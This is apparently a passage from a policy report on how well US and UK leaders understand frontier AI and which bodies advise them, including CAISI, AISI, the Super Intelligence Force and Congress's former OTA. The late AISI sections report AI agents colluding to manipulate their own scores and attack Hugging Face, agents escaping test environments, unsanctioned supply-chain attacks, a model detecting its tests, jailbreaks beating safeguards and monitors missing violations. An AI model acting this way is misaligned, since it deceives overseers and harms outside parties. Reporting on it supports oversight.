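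Forecasts are more useful because they can eventually be checked against events. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) asked 85 senior congressional staff whether Congress would pass various kinds of legislation in 2026. On limits to semiconductor exports, 58 per cent thought it unlikely and 19 per cent said they did not know. On each of the other nine subjects, which included cryptocurrency and the Farm Bill, no more than 8 per cent said they did not know. The 19 per cent represents only 16 people, but it suggests that even senior staff find chip controls unusually hard to follow. A year later, lawmakers had agreed to put three chip bills into the defence bill, so the majority may turn out to have been wrong.

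In a 2026 survey, 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, some of them serving in the US government, gave forecasts about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Respondents answered seventy questions, according to the think tank's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. *AI and the Future of National Security* gives 2032 as their median best guess for the arrival of AGI. Forty per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths.

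These answers suggest that at least some people in the security establishment have thought about advanced AI. They don't show that the respondents are well informed, since nobody can check a forecast for 2032 until then. People who will answer seventy questions about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues. A few forecasts that could be checked within a year, such as the next frontier model's score on a named hacking test, would have been better evidence of what the respondents know.

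### Two collections of public statements

Researchers can study what politicians have already said without having to persuade them to fill in a questionnaire. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a way to do this for the whole of Congress for a few hundred dollars. One AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's statements on AI. A second, GPT-4o, scored the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how much the member worried about a threat to humanity, and how far competition with China drove the member's views.

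Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members, from both parties, seemed to take AGI seriously. The author checked many quotations and found few errors, but called the scores noisy and the summaries subjective.

A member may score low on taking AGI seriously because they have never heard of AGI, or because they have read a great deal about it and concluded, as Narayanan and Kapoor might, that AI will spread slowly and remain under control. The second kind of member is well informed but would get a low score because the scale favors belief in a disputed prediction. A member can also score well by repeating a sentence that someone else wrote.

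Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, built her 2026 database by hand. She searched for public statements and bills, then classified members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. She found enough to classify 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were critical. Claude had found usable quotations from about 380 members, well over 100 more than Mathur classified, so the number of members who seem to have said nothing about AI depends a good deal on who searches and what they count.

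Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether their label was right, which the LessWrong author had not done. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Anxious communications staff for Democrats she had called critical told her that their bosses had more nuanced views, and she moved about a dozen of them to the mixed category. One was Dave Min, who had said at a roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI. In his reply to Mathur, he praised the "tremendous innovation" that AI was unleashing before turning to safety and jobs. Min may believe both, but his public statements evidently depend on the audience.

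The party split is hard to explain by differences in knowledge. At the end of 2024, a House task force of 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Less than two years later, the parties had moved apart. Democrats and Republicans are unlikely to have learned opposite facts about the technology in that time. Representative Seth Magaziner told Mathur that Trump's hands-off approach had set things back in Congress.

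Researchers who collect politicians' statements also cannot be sure who wrote them, so a fluent speech may reflect a helper's knowledge rather than the speaker's. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* describes an analysis of parliamentary debates with Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. The analysis attributed one in ten of the words in British debates to AI, although more than half of MPs barely used AI for speeches. Researchers at Edinburgh Napier and Chalmers universities looked for typical chatbot phrases instead, and found them in 243 of 4,200 Westminster speeches, according to LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?*. They attributed nothing to AI in the speeches of Andy Burnham or the other party leaders they checked. Politicians can also get help from other people. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from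 PauseAI, a campaign group, for helping him prepare, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025).

### What politicians have said about AI's capabilities

Some statements are specific enough to compare with the evidence, and several of the best in Congress come from members with technical training. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, programmed neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI models, at Fermilab in the 1990s. He says he has tracked the "exponential growth" of AI capabilities for decades. Strictly, exponential growth means growth by a constant factor in each period, and AISI's results on cyber tasks fit that definition.

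Lieu said in July 2025 that "we are now entering the era of AI agents", meaning systems that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. AISI's tests, published five months later, support this claim. He has also said that AI could "destroy the world, literally", and no test result available then or since could settle that. Don Beyer of Virginia, who enrolled in a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies, has described the usual reassurances, that AGI is far away or that people can always unplug a machine. He rejected them, saying he did not want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously".

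The LessWrong author concludes from these three men that "those who know the technology fear it". But the author started with the members most concerned about AI safety and then noticed that three of them had technical backgrounds. Testing the claim would require comparing the views of all members with technical training, including any who are relaxed about AI, with those of other members. García Martínez has slightly better evidence that training matters. She found that a parliamentarian's background in computer science affected the character of a meeting more than party did, though she does not claim that it made people more worried.

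Other members have used the terms of AI risk less carefully. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that at a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Jill Tokuda of Hawaii told Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, that his testimony "makes clear" that artificial superintelligence is "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". His testimony could show only his own view on a question that divides experts, about a technology that did not yet exist. The LessWrong author counts Tokuda among the 20 or so members who take AGI seriously, but notes that she had said very little about it in public.

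At the same hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois described a bill that would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and called this "just common sense". Even if the goal is common sense, a legal requirement needs a way to check whether a company has complied. García Martínez says that even leading experts do not know how to stop AI systems from deceiving their developers or resisting shutdown. A legislator who knew that would want to ask who would certify the system and what test they would use.

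British ministers tend to speak in terms too general to check. In February 2026, a peer asked when the government would ratify an international convention on AI and how it would implement it. Lord Leong began his answer for the government by saying that AI risks "do not respect national borders" and that Britain "remains at the forefront", according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026). The first statement can't be proved wrong, and neither shows whether he knows what current models can do. Peter Kyle's warning that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic is similar, because it doesn't indicate how likely he thought that was.

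Burnham did better in November 2026, when he read out AISI's conclusion with its caveat. This is evidence that he was briefed, but only weak evidence that he could defend the conclusion. His calls for international action and Trump's opposition to binding rules are even weaker evidence of what they understand, since they concern what each man wants.

Committee hearings are more likely than speeches to show what a minister knows, because members can keep asking follow-up questions until the minister runs out of prepared answers. In July 2026, the Business and Trade Committee questioned Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and two colleagues for its inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). But that inquiry was about work and business. To find out whether ministers understand frontier AI, a committee would have to ask about particular models and tests.

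### What a proper test would ask

*Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles* (Weichert, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing politicians' knowledge, but its subjects were 15 Americans with scientific training who worked on AI policy, rather than politicians. The researchers interviewed them before October 2023, asked whether they knew of any current efforts to make AI development and use ethical, and checked each answer against real documents. Nine of the 15 named at least one identifiable policy. Together they named 21, but one person accounted for ten of those. Only one mentioned a bill in Congress, which would have banned AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, and he had forgotten the details.

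If specialists remember so little, politicians may well remember less. But an open question measures what comes to mind in an interview, and some of the 15 would surely have recognised more of the policies from a list. Someone who can name a policy also may not know whether it works.

Advocates have come across factual gaps by accident, and these are more telling than low self-ratings. García Martínez found that British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people. Mass_Driver, an American advocate she quotes, met a member of Congress in February 2025 who did not know that people cannot simply read a language model's reasoning from its internal workings. Two months later, the director of a congressional district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. However, advocates tend to remember the meetings that shocked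 them, and there is no count of the people who already knew these things.

A proper test would put the same questions to a random sample of legislators and to the ministers responsible. Combs (2026), in *The most overrated AI question asked of politicians*, argues that voters shouldn't necessarily expect elected officials to be AI experts, and a good test would not require them to be. It would leave out the mathematics of neural networks and ask about facts that could change a decision, such as these:

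| Question | Answer | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| If a chip needs an export licence, can an American firm still sell it to China? | Yes, if BIS approves the sale | Whether Congress should limit BIS's discretion |
| Before November 2026, could a Chinese firm use restricted Nvidia chips without importing them? | Yes, by renting them in overseas data centres | Whether to control remote access |
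| If a model deceives its users, has an engineer programmed it to? | Normally not | Whether inspecting a developer's code is enough |
| In AISI's 2025 report, how fast was the length of some cyber tasks that models could finish unaided growing? | It doubled about every eight months | How often to review a testing rule |

Politicians should also say how sure they are of each answer, because ministers who know the limits of their knowledge can ask for help. Suppose two ministers each get six out of ten yes-or-no questions right, but one claims to be 90 per cent sure of every answer and the other 60 per cent. The Brier score, a standard way to score them, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The confident minister scores 0.33 and the cautious one 0.24. Someone who guessed at random and claimed to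 be 50 per cent sure every time would score 0.25, which is better than the confident minister's score.

Since leaders delegate, they should take the test twice, first alone and then a day later with help from their staff. A low first score matters less if the minister does well with help, because the staff can fill the gaps. If the minister does badly both times, more personal reading would only partly solve the problem. Persuading politicians to take part would be the harder task. They would need a firm promise of anonymity, and even then those who expected to do badly would be the most likely to refuse, so the results would probably overstate how much politicians know.

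## Who informs the President and Congress

A President who took that test with help could turn to a government testing centre, the intelligence agencies, a science office and a circle of investors and company heads. Members of Congress have much less help. A good adviser on frontier AI would have access to models before their release, when a warning can still prevent harm, and technical staff who can test a model or find flaws in someone else's test. The adviser would also be independent of both the companies and the politician, and so free to deliver bad news. The advice would reach the decision-maker without passing through several offices that each shorten it.

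### CAISI and its tests

The main civilian testing body is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining of regulations imposed "under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Its new tasks included searching foreign models for backdoors, hidden features that let an outsider take control. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

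Trump's instruction that federal agencies use the term "Super Intelligence" could make briefings harder to follow. Researchers use "superintelligence" for something that does not yet exist, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* pointed out the risk of confusion. An official warning the President about superintelligence in the researchers' sense must now explain that it doesn't mean the chatbots his departments already use.

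CAISI depends on developers to give it access to their models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all the major American developers were taking part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

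Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure the models' underlying capabilities. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of one, and users sometimes find ways around the refusals. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

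The agreements are voluntary. When they were announced, CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it, as Tom's Hardware noted. A developer can therefore decline a test without breaking any law.

CAISI also has little money. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart. If each technical employee cost an assumed $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The tests are also becoming more laborious. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only an AI agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight. They now need to examine every step, because an agent can make a serious mistake on the way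 to a correct booking.

CAISI has struggled to keep a director as well. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to take the job. The White House forced him out after four days. Officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Most of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, so a government that won't trust former employees, even after they give up their shares, will find it hard to recruit anyone suitable.

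### How a finding reaches the President

If CAISI had discovered early in 2026 that an unreleased model could break into the software that runs a power grid, it could have told the Commerce Secretary, shared the finding with other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce and published a version for the public. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, adds that the White House had made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. Five months after the June instruction, CAISI was still not publishing its assessments.

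The executive order created another route for the same finding. It gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities. They would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The government can then have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners.

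Companies had some say in how much the government would learn. A May draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order 06.02.2026* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group. The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The final order disclaims any power to license models or approve their release, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The 30 days of access therefore depend on the developer's consent, as CAISI's tests do.

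CAISI was already testing frontier models before release when the order was issued, though Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in such testing. Some administration officials were annoyed that the order seemed to give CAISI's work to a new group. The new tests also look narrower, since they measure cyber capabilities, while CAISI examines whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons. By McDermott's description, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking.

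Intelligence agencies supply most of what the President hears about foreign AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued the same month, requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The information ranges from chips and data centres to applications and government policy. The memorandum also gave the director and the NSA 120 days to send standard methods for testing national security systems to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser and head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It does not mention CAISI.

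Kratsios and Cairncross have since gained more control over CAISI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. The finding about the power grid would now probably go to Kratsios or Cairncross. The National Security Council, which with the Treasury directed November's chip rule, could then bring the departments together to advise the President.

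There is a good case for moving the testers at CAISI closer to the President. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and every extra office gives someone a chance to simplify the finding. As an invented example, suppose four officials pass a finding along in turn, and each keeps its main caveat 80 per cent of the time. The caveat reaches the President about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent if there are two officials. Supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that it could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

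Critics fear that the White House will change or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, says the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of how a model broke into a power grid might help someone do it again. But the government could publish a model's score and keep the method classified. Congress and outside researchers could then notice if the President's account of a model differed from the testers'. Such a public record would have been useful in June, when officials made Anthropic suspend two models, apparently on verbal evidence.

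### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its chairman, Jay Clayton, had been Director of National Intelligence for two months. He spent more than two decades at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped establish the cybersecurity practice, then ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, chaired the board of the investment company Apollo and served as a federal prosecutor in New York. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he is neither an AI researcher nor a technology executive.

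His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former venture capitalist. The other members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Scott Bessent. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's previous AI czar, take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

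These people can get the President's attention, but none of them is known for testing AI models, so they will depend on other people's technical work. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported that the Force had no budget and no statutory authority. It had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027, although the Force's charter allows an extension.

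In a television interview on 30 September, Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and said existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He may be right, and he may change his mind, but a chairman who starts with a firm view needs staff who know enough to argue with him, and it isn't clear that the Force has any.

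Ferguson's position is awkward too. His agency, the FTC, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research non-profit that tests models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. Companies may be less candid with the task force when one of its leaders is investigating them. But the FTC can demand documents that the task force can only request.

The Force first met in mid-October. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), it adopted a charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models. Sacks co-chairs that council. His expertise is in technology investment, and he warned earlier in the year that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. The studies could still be good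 if the council's members see CAISI's unpublished results and talk to the people who ran the tests.

By early December the Force appeared to have published no findings. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, partly to serve as its contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That may keep prosecutors from interfering with each other's work, but it will not give the President any new information about what models can do.

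### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had its own technology advisers. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, and the office produced about 750 reports over 23 years. The head of a congressional committee would request a study, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve it. The committee received the full report, and every member of Congress could read a summary. Some requests needed only a quick response, while detailed studies cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Transformer.

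Both parties had reason to trust the results because both sat on the board that approved studies. A Democratic chairman, for example, could not easily order a study designed to embarrass Republicans. Members who disagreed about what to do could at least start from the same description of the technology.

Congress closed the OTA in 1995 as part of a campaign for smaller government led by Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House. This saved $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who proposed a revival with Kevin Kosar in 2018, now thinks an equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. He also says it would have to work differently, because committees have lost some of their importance and an office that mainly served their chairs would miss many of the members who now shape legislation.

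Speed would be another difficulty. AISI found that the length of some cyber tasks that models can finish doubles every eight months. At that rate, a study that took a year to write would describe models that could finish tasks only about a third as long as the newest models could. But a technology office doesn't have to be that slow. Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA, and that office produced a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched. Some of what Congress needs to know also changes slowly, such as how developers train a model or why nobody can simply read its reasoning from its parameters.

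### What Congress uses now

The OTA's closest successor is a team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which took on the OTA's mission in 2019 and has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Its staff cover science and technology in general, so only some of them can work on AI. But Congress could expand the team without agreeing on the design of a new agency.

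The Congressional Research Service writes background reports and answers questions from members. It works mostly with information that others have collected. In its 2025 report on chip controls, for example, it told Congress that BIS had stopped publishing its annual figures on trade with China, but it could not supply them. It is far better able to explain how a licence works than to judge whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

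Committee staff are the closest to decisions, because they draft bills and prepare the questions for hearings. A committee can also compel a company to produce documents, which neither the Research Service nor CAISI can do. But the staff answer to the committee's leaders, and few have the technical background to know which documents to demand. Kosar has suggested spending more on committee staff and creating a congressional office for regulation, where cost-benefit specialists could examine proposed rules in detail.

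Fellowships bring in people with technical training. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship sends experts in emerging technology to Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career conservative staff, and Stanford University runs an annual AI boot camp for congressional aides. These programmes let an office get expert help without paying a salary that competes with OpenAI's.

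Some critics object that the fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Funders may influence who gets a place and which subjects seem urgent, even if they never give fellows instructions. Kosar replies that even industry-funded programmes do more good than harm, particularly if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he also asks why Congress relies on the private sector for these people when it could hire them itself. Permanent employees would stay after the fellows left and would remember what companies had promised at earlier hearings.

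Companies have the money and the information to fill the gaps. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than the OTA's final annual budget in today's money. Meta and Google lobby on many other subjects, so the total is higher than what these four companies spent on AI lobbying, but it also leaves out every other company.

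An aide whose boss wants "to do something on AI" needs an explanation quickly, and a developer can provide one free, with an engineer to answer questions. Even independent training programmes include the companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's network for senior policymakers, for example, offers trips to San Francisco to hear from AI firms. These visits are useful because only the developers can describe how a new model was built, but aides also need a way to check what they are told. CAISI's public assessments provided one for some models until the White House stopped them. Stopping them made Congress more dependent on the companies, whether or not the White House intended that.

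OpenAI, though, talked to officials about the importance of keeping CAISI's powers, and in June it called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. A company that wanted only to control what politicians heard would have little reason to do this. OpenAI may prefer testers it already knows to security agencies that might delay its products, but in this case its interest seems to match the public's.

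Companies also contribute to testing standards. NIST's AI consortium, which lets companies, universities and other organisations advise on how to measure AI, had grown to about 280 members by 2026. NIST has not released records of the consortium's meetings or results, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, so members of Congress cannot easily tell whose advice NIST followed.

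### How the advisers compare

| Adviser | Access to unreleased models | Technical staff | Independence | Direct line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes, with the developer's consent | Skilled, but very little money | Weak, since the White House removed a director and stopped its reports | To the White House, more so since October |
| NSA and other intelligence agencies | Yes, with consent, under the June order | Strong in cybersecurity | From companies, but not from the President | To the President, through Clayton |
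| Super Intelligence Force | None of its own | Apparently little | Weak, with industry figures taking part | To the President |
| GAO's technology team | No regular access | More than 100 people across all technologies | Strong | To Congress |
| Congressional Research Service | No | Some specialists | Strong | To members and committees |
| Committee staff | Only what they can obtain from others | Few | They work for the committee's leaders | To the people who write the bills |
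| Fellows | No | Good, but temporary | Varies with the funder | To the office that hosts them |
| Company briefers | Yes, to their own | The best | None from their employer | To anyone who will meet them |

The advisers who can examine unreleased models all depend on the President or the companies, while the most independent advisers have to work from what others release. Private testing firms, whose work the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted, don't solve this problem because the companies can limit what the firms see and stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what government testing is for if companies are encouraged to hire their own evaluators. One answer is that government testers can use classified information about what hostile states are trying to do, and can take a finding to the President against the developer's wishes.

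A revived OTA would not have early access to models either, unless Congress or the developers arranged it, and by Graves's estimate it would cost ten times what CAISI receives. Congress could do more with less money by giving CAISI a permanent legal basis and requiring it to send its findings to the relevant committees when it sends them to the White House, in classified form where necessary. The committees would need people to interpret the findings, and some of GAO's technologists could start while Congress decided whether to hire more.

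## Who informs the Prime Minister and Parliament

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test AI systems. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe" and described a better understanding of those systems as the first step. Ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. In November 2026 its directors gave Andy Burnham much the same warning, now backed by three years of research.

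### What AISI can do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation, not a regulator, so it can test a model and report its findings but cannot stop a company from releasing it. It studies how much models help with cyber attacks, how well their safeguards work, whether they behave as their developers intend, and whether they can carry out AI research by themselves. It also advises officials. Peter Wallich, formerly its senior AI risk adviser, helped prepare the rest of the government for advanced AI, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

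AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. Assuming each technical employee costs $250,000 a year, AISI could pay for 320 and CAISI for 40. The £500 million in the latest Budget must also pay for cyber defence and the protection of public services, so AISI won't receive all of it.

The AI Security Institute gets models early under voluntary agreements with the main developers. By early 2024 it had tested one frontier model before release. That April it ran a wider exercise on models that were already public and found that even basic jailbreaks could get past their safeguards. By December 2025 its testers needed several hours, up from minutes, to find a jailbreak that defeated a model's safety rules in general. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that they could still get around the safeguards of every system they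 tested.

That report was fairly reassuring, because AISI had seen no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model it tested. Nine months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) described a model that attacked targets outside its assignment, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Testers had switched off the software that normally blocks such attacks. Because AISI publishes both good and bad news, its warnings are more believable than a campaigner's. It also published both reports under its own name, which CAISI has not been able to do since June.

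AISI's findings can reach ministers quickly. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The same month Liz Kendall, then Science Secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that new models could find weaknesses that once took rare expertise to find. The ministers seem to have understood the main point, whether they got it from AISI or from the National Cyber Security Centre, with which AISI shares work.

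### The letter of 29 November

The AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated Sunday 29 November. Burnham asked for it to be published, and it appeared the next afternoon, the day he went before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. According to 10 Downing Street, he had also spoken that Saturday to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asking what they were seeing in their own research and how much the pace worried them.

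The letter is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use today's models to build the next ones. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the directors thought AI progress could accelerate markedly as early as 2027. They also warned that signs of self-improvement may appear only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

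Automation could cause problems well before people stop being involved. If models write more code and run more experiments than a company's staff can check, the company will use other models to check the work. Any mistakes those models miss may end up in the next generation of models, which will do the next round of checking.

Most of the evidence that research is speeding up came from the companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a critical commentary on a German blog, gives the fullest account of the figures. OpenAI said that for every day one of its researchers works, the AI agents they direct do almost six eight-hour days of work on average, up from half a day at the start of the year. Without help, the agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that last several hours. At Anthropic, AI models led 26 per cent of research and development in August, up from less than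 1 per cent in February. METR, a non-profit that tests models, estimated from internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

These numbers measure different things, and some are only loosely connected to progress, since an agent can work for eight hours and produce nothing useful. Inc. Russia adds that OpenAI's agents would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' salaries in September, but the comparison uses OpenAI's customer prices and leaves out the researchers' pay in shares. It shows that OpenAI uses agents a great deal, not that they do twice as much research as the staff. METR's estimate is closer to what a Prime Minister needs to know, though METR also had to rely on data from inside the companies. Anthropic had recorded no case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

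The letter's other subject is whether people can still supervise these systems. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flags around 100,000 of their transcripts, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. If, for illustration, 100 of the flagged transcripts recorded something serious, staff who picked 50 at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing even one. They presumably start with the worst-looking cases, which would improve the odds a good deal, but how much would depend on how well the monitor ranks them.

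Monitors make mistakes too. When testers used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to watch another model, it missed 19 per cent of known rule violations, but it missed 51 per cent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, ai-monitor reports. This is surprising because the extra information should have helped. The written reasoning may have made violations look reasonable. If so, a company could weaken its supervision by letting the monitor read that reasoning.

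In AISI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test, so a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Recognising the tests doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra changed its behaviour, but AISI cannot rule that out.

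The directors could also cite a real failure. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another spent five days coordinating to manipulate their own scores, and around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported the break-in. A developer can't promptly warn a government about agent activity it hasn't detected.

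De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The Straits Times quotes them as seeing "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also told Burnham that no known method fully ensures that models act as their developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of a German television report. Current techniques may turn out to work on much more capable systems, but a company that wants to build one should have to show that its safeguards will hold, and by AISI's account no company can.

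The directors acknowledged that they could be wrong, because progress might slow if companies run short of computing power or new training data, or if models remain poor at interpreting ambiguous results. They admitted that they did not know when AI development would speed up or by how much, and Inc. Russia notes that much of the directors' data came from the developers' own assessments. A Prime Minister could reasonably trust their account of supervision, part of which rests on AISI's tests, more than their account of the speed of AI development.

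AISI's conclusion that capabilities could outrun control depends on both parts of the argument. If progress slows, researchers get more time to improve their safety techniques, and if the techniques improve quickly, faster progress is less dangerous. The directors called themselves "highly uncertain" in the sentence that Burnham read to the committee, but gave no probability. One minister might take that to mean a 5 per cent chance and another 50 per cent, and they would probably want different policies.

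AISI can also misjudge the pace of AI progress. It spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error had started the model further inside the network than AISI intended, so the prediction may not have been as wrong as it looks. Still, "highly uncertain" evidently includes the possibility of faster progress than AISI expects.

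Burnham kept the caveat when he spoke to MPs, but Downing Street's press release left out the words "highly uncertain". The release quotes him as saying "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Anyone who read only the release would have thought AISI was more confident than it was.

### The models Britain could not test

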